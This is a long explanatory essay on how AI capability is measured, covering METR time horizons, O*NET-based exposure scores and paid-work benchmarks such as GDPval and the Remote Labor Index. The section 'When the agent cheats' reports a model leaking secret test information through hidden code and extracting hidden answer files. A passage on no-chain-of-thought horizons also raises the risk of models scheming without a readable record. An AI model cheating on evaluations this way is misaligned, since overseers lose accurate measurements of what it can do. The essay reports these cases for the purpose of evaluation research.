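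A developer could also exploit the small number of tasks. The paper that introduced HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, describes the topic of each task. A company could train a model on similar cybersecurity contests and lengthen the model's time horizon without improving its other programming skills. Shash42 shows that this is possible but does not show that anyone has done it. METR keeps the tasks private, so a model cannot memorise the answers, but it could still practise the same kind of problem.

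METR concedes much of this point. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark, so any automatically marked test could also be used for training. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies use in training, which is hard for a small nonprofit. METR also tends to write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. This keeps the test useful for longer, but it means that METR's guess about what AI will soon learn affects which tasks the test includes.

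### Other kinds of work

When METR applied the same method outside software, it found similar horizons in mathematics. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on that work. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. These figures come from 2025 and early 2026 and are surely too low for current models, but they show that a single system's horizons can differ greatly between kinds of work.

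In some fields, human time is a poor predictor of AI success. When METR tested questions about videos, it found little correlation between the two and concluded that the metric wasn't sound there. One could still calculate an agent's 50% horizon, because a curve can be fitted to almost any results, but the number would mean very little. Kwa also mentions SWE-Lancer, a test made of freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found that a job's price, which should reflect how long it takes, had no correlation with whether a model succeeded, and Kwa did not know why.

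Matthias Mertens and colleagues tested a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (April 2026), using thousands of evaluations by workers. Nguyen and Fithian report that human time was a weak predictor of AI success on these tasks too. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) presents the research as a challenge to the view, suggested by METR's work, that models go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years.

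The disagreement is about how steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, AI improves like a wave, with tasks of one length becoming easy while AI still fails at much longer ones. If it barely falls, AI gets slightly better at short and long tasks together, like a rising tide.

A flat curve also makes the horizon very sensitive to small changes in success rate. Suppose an agent's success rate at its old horizon rises from 50% to 55%, which adds 0.2 to the log-odds. With GPT-5's slope of 0.565 per doubling of task length, the horizon grows by 0.2/0.565 ≈ 0.36 doublings, or about 28%. With a slope of 0.1, the same improvement adds two doublings, which makes the horizon four times as long. An employer might hardly notice the improvement, but it would look large on a chart of horizons.

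Both results could be right for the tasks they cover. Long software tasks tend to have many steps that depend on one another, so an agent has more chances to make a fatal mistake. In other occupations, a task may take a person hours because it involves a lot of reading or writing, which a language model does quickly. METR's steep curve for software therefore probably doesn't hold for AI in general, and a forecaster can't simply apply it to office work.

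Horizons also depend on whether a model can write out its reasoning before it answers. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports tests on 43 benchmarks in which models had to answer directly, without this "chain of thought". GPT-5.5's horizon in these tests was about three minutes. The researchers wanted to know how much a model could work out without a written record that people could check, since a model that can reason at length without one may be harder to understand and more likely to scheme. For that purpose, three minutes is more useful than the many hours leading agents can manage with their full set of tools.

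### Passing the tests and finishing the work

The tasks in METR's suite are also tidier than most jobs, and Kwa and colleagues found in the original study that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR also reports that agents perform substantially worse when a person judges the whole result than when automatic tests score it. In the small 2025 study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet described earlier, none of the submissions METR reviewed was ready to use.

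Later models have done better. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary, software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. They objected to the quality of the code and to changes that didn't follow the project's conventions. The 2025 study used different tasks and judges, so the change from none to half doesn't measure how fast models improved. But in both cases, test scores overstated how much of the work was finished.

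Judging whole outputs has problems too, because maintainers also reject many changes from human programmers, sometimes over matters of taste. Measuring how much of the rejection is specific to AI would require the same maintainers to review human and AI changes without knowing which were which. If they also rejected half of the human changes, the gap would disappear.

Companies' internal records show a similar drop. In November, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks that employees give them than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. Task length is clearly not the only reason, since the figures Udinmwen reports also vary widely with the type of work. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, according to Faisal.

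Naam compares those estimates with benchmark horizons extrapolated from the models' scores on Epoch's capability index, because METR hasn't measured these models. For OpenAI, the benchmark figure is about nine hours (33 × 16 minutes), and any error in the extrapolation would directly change the ratio. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks would predict. Agents may be improving slowly at real work, or employees, who choose what to give them, may be attempting harder tasks as the agents get better, which would hold the success rate down even if the agents were improving fast.

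### Tasks that need judgement

METR tried to measure less tidy work directly in its November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks related to AI research in which success depends on judgement and no program can check the answer. One was the evaluation-design task mentioned earlier, where METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 scored at a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Even so, METR's staff did not want to use even the best designs. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

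These results are some evidence that models have weaker judgement than their week-long software horizons suggest. But there were only a few such tasks, and METR itself set the standard for useful evaluations. It would help to know how often its staff's first ideas meet that standard. Time is also a poor measure of how difficult it is to design an evaluation, because a researcher might have a good idea in ten minutes or fail to have one in a month.

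According to Faisal, Matt Putz of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that tasks requiring judgement are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Time horizons are most reliable for work that a computer can check, which is also the work that developers can most easily train models to do. If progress on judgement is slower, a chart made mostly of checkable tasks will not show it.

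### How much time agents save

An agent with an eight-hour horizon saves less than a working day even when it succeeds, because somebody has to write the instructions, wait for the agent and check the result. METR says some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that can be automated. An agent that needs ten corrections of six minutes each takes up an hour of somebody's time. A better agent that needs only five corrections takes up the same hour if its mistakes are subtler and take 12 minutes each to fix.

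In a 2025 METR trial, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools from early that year, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's research. The developers still believed that AI had made them faster.

This result is consistent with the time horizons of the same period, because METR's horizons compare agents with newcomers, while an experienced developer already knows what an agent or a newcomer has to find out. The developers may also have spent more time checking and correcting the AI's work than they noticed. But the trial shows that a longer horizon does not necessarily save anyone time, and that people's impressions of their own speed are unreliable. The second finding will probably hold up longer, since the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's.

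In 2026, METR moved away from treating the 19% as a fixed fact about AI. Its February progress report links to an update with new data on how much AI speeds up developers, and to a separate attempt to estimate time savings by automatically analysing transcripts of coding agents. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot with a different design, which randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster.

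The people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Unlike a time horizon, this comparison measures how much a person and an AI system achieve together. It also doesn't require anyone to work without AI, which developers who rely on these tools might refuse to do. But the speed-up is relative to using Opus 4.6, not to working without AI. It also comes from a single task with an easily measured result, so we can't tell from it whether Fable 5 would help as much with planning a research project.

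### When the agent cheats

A horizon also depends on what counts as success, which has become a serious problem because agents sometimes cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

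METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The choice of scoring can matter this much because cheating can make up a large share of the attempts at very long tasks. Suppose an agent makes ten such attempts, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cases of cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. The tasks are therefore longer than the agent's 50% time horizon if cheating counts as failure, but shorter if it counts as success.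 When there are few long tasks, the rest of the data cannot settle which scoring is right.

None of the three treatments is clearly correct. Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense to a customer, who wanted the work and didn't get it. But an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so the 11.3-hour estimate could understate its ability. Counting cheats as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that when METR discarded cheats, it lost data from some of its most informative tasks. An agent may also be more likely to cheat on tasks it can't do honestly, in which case the remaining attempts would overstate its ability.

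Sol's ranking depends on how cheating is scored. It is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when cheating counts as failure, according to Transformer. It would be far ahead of Opus 4.6 if cheating counted as success.

METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. This was sensible, but it meant judging a model by a trend that METR would normally use models to establish. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so a small change in the instructions might have produced a different horizon. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

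An agent that cheats on a test by breaking into hidden files has also shown skill at getting around restrictions, which matters to anyone who has to contain it. Researchers calculating a time horizon can only count the cheating as a failure, count it as ordinary work, or leave it out.

### A trend in several datasets

These criticisms weaken the estimates of time horizons more than the finding that horizons grow exponentially. ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times barely affected the doubling time, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons there had very different lengths. On the 43 benchmarks in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019, even without a chain of thought. That is also exponential growth, but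 at about half the speed of METR's long-run trend in software.

In METR's note, Kwa regards the slope of the time-horizon trend over several years as the most important result, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Growth in the horizon from seconds to hours is clear evidence of progress even if each estimate is off by a factor of two, but an error that large makes it hard to compare two models released a few months apart.

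Some critics think the uncertainty hides even obvious differences between models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly more capable. But some of the error affects all models alike, so Kwa notes that the margin of error for a comparison is a bit smaller than the separate intervals suggest.

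The uncertainty in any one model's time horizon is still large. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote of having no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half.

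## Lists of occupational tasks

METR's time horizons mostly measure software work, so they can't show how much of an accountant's or a lawyer's job AI could do. Economists who want to cover every kind of work usually start with a list of the tasks in each occupation and estimate how many of them AI could do or speed up. The result is a share, such as "60% of an accountant's tasks", which is easy to misread as a forecast that 60% of accountants will lose their jobs.

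### How O*NET describes a job

The usual list is O*NET (the Occupational Information Network), a database that the US Department of Labor maintains. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI's impact on work and found that 16 used it. O*NET breaks each occupation down into short task statements, such as "prepare adjusting journal entries" for accountants. According to *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), version 29.2 contained 18,796 statements for 923 occupations, or about 20 per occupation.

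O*NET classifies tasks as core or supplementary to an occupation. Survey respondents rate each task's importance on a five-point scale and its frequency on a seven-point scale, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". O*NET also sorts occupations into five job zones by the education, experience and training they require, from about three months of preparation in Zone 1 to four years or more in Zone 5.

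*Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills* explains that analysts first filled in the database, and that surveys of workers and occupational experts now update it. Updates take a long time to reach every occupation. Release 30.0 included new task ratings for 78 occupations, about one in twelve, according to the National Center for O*NET Development's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*.

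An accountant at a small charity and one at a large bank share the same list of tasks. According to *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018), a government filing on how the programme collects its data, the aim is to help users distinguish between occupations, not necessarily to capture subtle differences between jobs in different industries.

### From a list to an exposure score

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, used O*NET to estimate how much work language models could affect. They call a task exposed if a model, or software built on one, would let a person do it in half the time or less without loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4 gave each task one of three labels:

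- No exposure (E0): the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- Direct exposure (E1): a chatbot alone could halve the time.
- Exposure with added software (E2): a chatbot alone couldn't halve the time, but software built on the model could.

An occupation's score is then

score = (number of E1 tasks + *w* × number of E2 tasks) / number of tasks

where *w* is the weight for tasks that need added software. Eloundou and colleagues calculate the score with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1.

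Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, of which four have direct exposure, four need added software and two have no exposure. If the tasks that need added software get a weight of 0, the score is 4/10 = 0.4. With a weight of 0.5 it is (4 + 2)/10 = 0.6, and with a weight of 1 it is 8/10 = 0.8. The lowest score covers what a chatbot could speed up by itself, and the highest applies if companies build all the necessary software. The middle score roughly allows for the investment this would take.

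Eloundou and colleagues also give core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones in most of their results. If the four directly exposed tasks are supplementary and the other six are core, the total weight is 4 + 12 = 16, and the three scores fall to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

The choice of weight matters just as much for the whole economy, so a single figure is hard to interpret without its weight. Based on the human raters' judgments, the share of occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed is 2.3% with the lowest weight, 21.6% with the middle one and 47.3% with the highest.

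The labels themselves are also not very reliable. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task had direct exposure, but each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, so assigning it at random at that rate would have produced about 75% agreement. The correlation between their labels was 0.22, though it rose to 0.59 with the middle weight. The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. Putka and colleagues see this as a general problem, because people who understand a job often don't know what AI can do, and people who know what AI can do often don't understand the job. The direct-exposure labels are also out of date, since they refer to the chatbots of early 2023.

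Years of preparation are clearly a poor guide to which occupations AI will affect first. Jobs that take longer to prepare for should be less exposed if the work that is hard for people is also hard for AI. But with the middle weight, the share of workers whose occupations are more than half exposed rises from zero in Job Zone 1 (the least preparation) to 34.5% in Zone 4, then falls to 26.5% in Zone 5 (the most). Many jobs that need little preparation are physical, which probably explains much of the pattern. Exposure measures time saved, so a high score in Zone 4 doesn't mean that AI could do those jobs alone.

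### Exposure, use and success

An exposure score is an estimate of what AI *could* speed up. Researchers can also look at which tasks people already use AI for, or at how often it succeeds. These can give very different figures for the ten-task occupation:

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Tasks that AI could speed up, including with added software | 8 of 10 tasks: 0.8 |
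| Observed use | Tasks for which people already use AI | 5 of 10 tasks: 0.5 |
| Effective coverage | Share of working time spent on those tasks, multiplied by AI's success rate | 30% of time × 70% success: 0.21 |

The Anthropic Economic Index is the main source on observed use. Anthropic matches conversations with its Claude models to O*NET tasks and calculates the share of each occupation's tasks that appear in them. In the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) also asked about 9,700 users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Across occupations, their answers rose with both observed use and theoretical exposure, but were generally higher than observed use and lower than theoretical exposure.

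People with at least 15 years of experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. Anthropic suggests that experienced workers may have knowledge of their workplace that AI can't easily copy. They may also have different tasks, since employers tend to give well-defined work to beginners, but O*NET lists the same tasks for both groups.

Claude's users aren't typical workers. Computer and mathematical occupations made up about 30% of respondents but only 4% of US employment. Managers were 23% of respondents, yet management tasks accounted for 4% of sessions, so managers seem to use Claude mostly for things other than managing. A task can also be missing from the data because an employer forbids AI or uses another company's product, even if Claude could do it well.

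*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses a different record of people's behaviour, the instruction files they publish on the code-sharing site GitHub to teach agents particular tasks. These files cover nearly the full range of O*NET occupations. But technically sophisticated early adopters wrote most of them, so a file for an occupation doesn't show that ordinary workers in that occupation use agents.

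How often people use AI for a task is also a poor guide to how much the task matters. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions but an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Researchers rated coming up with ideas as more important to their results, but used Claude for it much less. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science. But scientists looking for a research direction often asked AI to propose what to investigate, and one such message could affect a year's work.

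How often people use AI for a task doesn't show how often it succeeds, either. In January, Anthropic (2026) added measures of success, task complexity and the autonomy users gave Claude to the index. A summary of that edition, *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), gives a success rate of 66% for tasks that need a college education. But Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it can't see whether the user later found a mistake.

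Tests with a marking scheme avoid this problem but cover less of each job. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives leading models a score of 0.88 for economists, based on 114 items. Those items cover only two of the ten O*NET work activities that the benchmark's designers considered relevant to economists. The models could get almost any score on the other eight.

### Which occupations benchmarks neglect

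In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to occupations and skills in O*NET. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks in total, and they took a sample from each large one. Two people checked 90 of the results and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, a field that Wang and colleagues put at 7.6% of US employment. (Anthropic's figure is 4%, which would make the imbalance worse.) The neglected fields include several where people do most of their work on computers:

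| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this uneven coverage to benchmark designers' preference for tasks that they can describe in a few sentences and check automatically. A program is easier to check than a decision about which of two departments should get more money. The benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and largely leave out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

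Together, the benchmarks cover 13 of O*NET's 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of its 41 skill categories (85.4%). A category counts as covered if even one task falls in it, so these percentages are generous. GDPval, a benchmark of paid work that also draws on O*NET, covers 11 of the 23 families with only 220 tasks, while SWE-bench covers three with more than 2,000 bug reports.

Covering more occupations takes a lot of work, so some designers sample skills instead. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) starts with 2,131 computer tasks from 287 occupations and uses a small set of representative tasks for each shared skill, such as data analysis or writing. This is sensible if an agent that can analyse one company's sales can also analyse a hospital's waiting times, but testing agents on the representative tasks doesn't show whether they generalise in this way.

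### Epoch's list for AI research

O*NET is too coarse to measure how much of AI research AI can do. Its closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", with 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost everything an AI researcher does.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a separate list of more than 60 tasks in six phases:

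1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training, tests and the hardware they need.
5. Analyse experiments, models and outside work.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

Epoch split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. "Run", for example, includes watching a training run for problems, keeping large computer clusters working and keeping the finished model available to users. Epoch's staff also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement).

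Epoch acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, and averaging them would hide large differences in how a laboratory uses AI. The average would be 3 if AI did half of the tasks by itself (5) and were marginal in the other half (1), but also if AI did large chunks of every task under close direction. Epoch also points out that future AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. For example, AI systems that share information directly may never need to write a memo, so they could make progress despite a low rating for memos.

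When OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by these phases, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. By August, technical help and monitoring runs had also grown notably.

The minimal share of high-level planning mentioned earlier is hard to interpret because OpenAI measured the shares in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. Writing a program takes thousands of tokens, while a decision to drop a project can take one sentence, so planning would be a small share of tokens even if agents did all of it. Fortune (2026) reported the finding as a minimal share of the *work* that researchers hand off, which doesn't follow from a share of tokens. OpenAI separately states that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It could track whether that is changing by counting how often researchers adopt an agent's proposal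 about what to do next.

### Jobs as bundles of dependent tasks

Even a perfect list might not show how close AI is to doing a job. The argument has three premises:

1. The tasks in a job depend on each other.
2. Task statements are too coarse to show which parts of a task AI can do.
3. Lists leave out much of the coordination and responsibility in a job.

If these are true, AI could do a large share of the listed tasks and still be far from doing the job.

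The first premise is the strongest. Suppose a job consists of ten steps, all of which must be right for the result to be usable. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time, independently of the others, would score 95% on a test of the separate steps but get all ten right only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time.

Dependence also limits how much time AI saves. If each task in the ten-task occupation takes an hour and AI halves the time for the eight exposed ones, the job takes 2 + 4 = 6 hours instead of ten. Even if AI did those eight tasks instantly, the other two would still take two hours, so the job could go at most five times as fast. OpenAI expects that in research, too, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of people's effort and become the bottlenecks.

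Anthropic's study of scientists includes an economic model of this effect, in which the last few tasks can matter a lot. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with AI's current abilities, but grows up to 15- or 16-fold if AI does every step that isn't physical. The study presents these results as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts.

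A single standard activity in O*NET can cover very different work. Eloundou and colleagues found that casino cashiers and online merchants share the activity "execute sales or other financial transactions", though the cashier has to count out money in person and the merchant can do everything on a computer. A rater who sees only the activity can't tell which kind of work it involves.

The O*NET programme's own review supports the third premise. In it, Putka and colleagues point out that work psychologists have long treated job performance as more than doing assigned tasks, because organisations also depend on other kinds of behaviour. They expect AI to affect these behaviours much less, and think existing studies may have overstated how far AI can automate jobs.

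*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) describes one attempt to correct for this, a score that drops by 25% when a task involves dealing with people, with a further penalty for tasks that carry legal responsibility, such as certifying a document or prescribing a drug. A keyword search flagged 13.8% of 4,577 tasks for at least one penalty, and a broader set of phrases flagged 25.0%. The difference is large, so the correction depends heavily on how O*NET happened to word each task.

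Eloundou and colleagues raised most of these doubts themselves. They wrote that if tasks don't represent how people do most of the work in an occupation, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated".

The objection is convincing against adding up task scores and calling the total a share of the job, but much weaker against making the list. Wang and colleagues could show that benchmarks neglect legal work only because they had a list with legal work on it. When Anthropic's staff judged that a model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, outsiders couldn't see which parts of the job each person had considered. With Epoch's list, a reader can dispute a rating, add a missing task or compare this year's ratings with last year's.

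Putka and colleagues recommend that O*NET publish 16 separate measures, some for knowledge, skills or tasks and others for whole jobs. Most would distinguish AI that assists a person from AI that acts without human approval. They propose that several language models produce the ratings, which would make frequent updates affordable. But different models may make the same errors about what AI can do, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the ratings are accurate unless someone also checked them against real work.

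### Exposure and employment in 2026

Exposure scores alone don't predict whether employment will rise or fall. If accountants can do most of their tasks in half the time, a firm could employ fewer of them or take on more clients. Finding out which happens requires comparing employment over time in occupations with high and low scores. Interviews and company records are less direct evidence, but they can show how employers respond.

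Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles. A count of layoffs would miss most of this. But the interviews cover only Claude's customers, and companies also hire less for reasons unrelated to AI.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in Anthropic's own hiring. Junior technical positions make up a smaller share than before, and the shift came as agents' working hours grew rapidly. Since both happened in one fast-changing company, the timing alone doesn't show that agents caused the shift.

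In the June survey, early-career workers said AI could do the largest share of their work and were the most worried about losing their jobs. But the people who handed whole tasks to Claude most often were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. This may be because people who are enthusiastic about AI delegate more to it. Both groups were also making predictions, which may turn out to be wrong.

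The content of jobs is changing too. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees now spend time monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them, and hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement. An exposure score based on an older task list leaves out this new work, including the checking that takes up some of the time AI saves.

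## Benchmarks built from paid work

An exposure score depends on someone's guess about whether AI could speed up a task. Researchers can test AI systems more directly by giving them work that people do for pay and having humans judge the results. They call such a test an economic-value benchmark. Because it samples the work itself, its validity depends mainly on whether the sample is representative and whether the judges' standard matches that of a real client or employer.

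The two best-known benchmarks built from paid work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, date from autumn 2025, and their results seemed to contradict each other. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against experienced professionals in GDPval, but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index well enough for a client to accept the result.

### How OpenAI chose the work in GDPval

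Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval*, named after gross domestic product (GDP), from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o labelled each task in an occupation's O*NET list as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

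OpenAI then hired people from these occupations to write tasks based on their own work, 30 per occupation and 1,320 in total. The writers needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the finished product that a professional made in response. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a prospective client from a spreadsheet of prices. At least three other experts reviewed each task.

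The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation. Every occupation therefore counts equally, whatever its total wages, and despite the benchmark's name, a score of 50% doesn't mean that AI can do half of the work as measured by its contribution to GDP.

### What a win-or-tie rate means

OpenAI hired more professionals from the same occupations to score the models. Each grader saw the request and its files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The AI won if the grader preferred its work to the human's. The win-or-tie rate also counts cases where the grader thought the two were equally good.

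The graders could sometimes guess which product came from AI. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude models often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a single verdict is not very reliable. OpenAI reduced the noise by collecting nine comparisons per task for each model.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. Ties count towards this rate, so the level that indicates parity with the professionals is above 50% and depends on how many ties there are. If two equally good workers tie 14% of the time, each wins 43% of the comparisons and has a win-or-tie rate of 57%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Graders preferred its work more than twice as often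 as they preferred the professional's, and the much stronger models of late 2026 would presumably do better.

A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing work and most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, with about 3% in the catastrophic category, which includes insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, about 1.8% of all its work was catastrophic, or one piece in 55. At that rate, an employee who did one such task every working day would produce catastrophic work about every 11 weeks. OpenAI didn't rate the professionals' work the same way, so we don't know how much better they would have done.

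Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time an expert would save by letting a model try first, checking the result and redoing the task if it wasn't good enough. If *H* is the expert's time for the task, *M* the model's time, *R* the time for the check and *w* the model's win rate, the expected time is

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, so *T* ≈ 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes. Although GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the expert, using it would cut the expert's time by only about 11%. An expert using the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, would have been faster working alone. Even a model that always won would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, unless checking also got quicker. The formula somewhat understates the models' usefulness, because it counts every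 losing output as useless when many were good enough to use. But it also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the expert misses.

OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval covers only digital tasks, each given to the model in one prompt with all the context it needs. The model can't ask questions or get feedback, and no task depends on proprietary software, confidential data or a conversation with a colleague. In a separate experiment, OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, so GPT-5 had to work out where to find the data and what format to use. It did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. On the job ladders described earlier, senior employees differ from interns largely in how well they handle this kind of ambiguity.

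The test is also getting easier in one respect. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the public tasks are set at a date that has passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them for paying clients. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, recruited 358 freelancers through the platform Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each old project, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. After checking 550 projects and adding some from elsewhere, they kept 240. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5), and the average price was $633. One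 project was to make five short 3D animations of a new pair of earbuds, and another was to build a playable web game.

Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The AI's work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's did, but evaluators forgive small flaws similar to those in the freelancer's version. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

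When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Evaluators found that 45.6% of the AI work was of poor quality, 35.7% was incomplete, and 17.6% had problems such as corrupt or empty files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judged well. Two people who each approved 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²), because both would reject nearly everything. More convincingly, the researchers re-examined every approval and reviewed AI work on 50 randomly chosen projects, where they found no wrongful rejections. But a sample of 50 is still consistent with a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8%, more than double the top score at launch.

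The choice of projects also lowered the score. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. This makes sense for a test that should stay informative for years, but it means the automation rate isn't an estimate for remote work as a whole. If writing made up a quarter of freelance work, and AI could do 80% of it and 2.5% of the rest, the overall rate would be 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 2.5% ≈ 22%. The index also excludes work that involves a team or regular contact with the client, and AI might do badly there, so the rate for all remote work could be higher or lower than the published one.

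### From 2.5% to 15.8%

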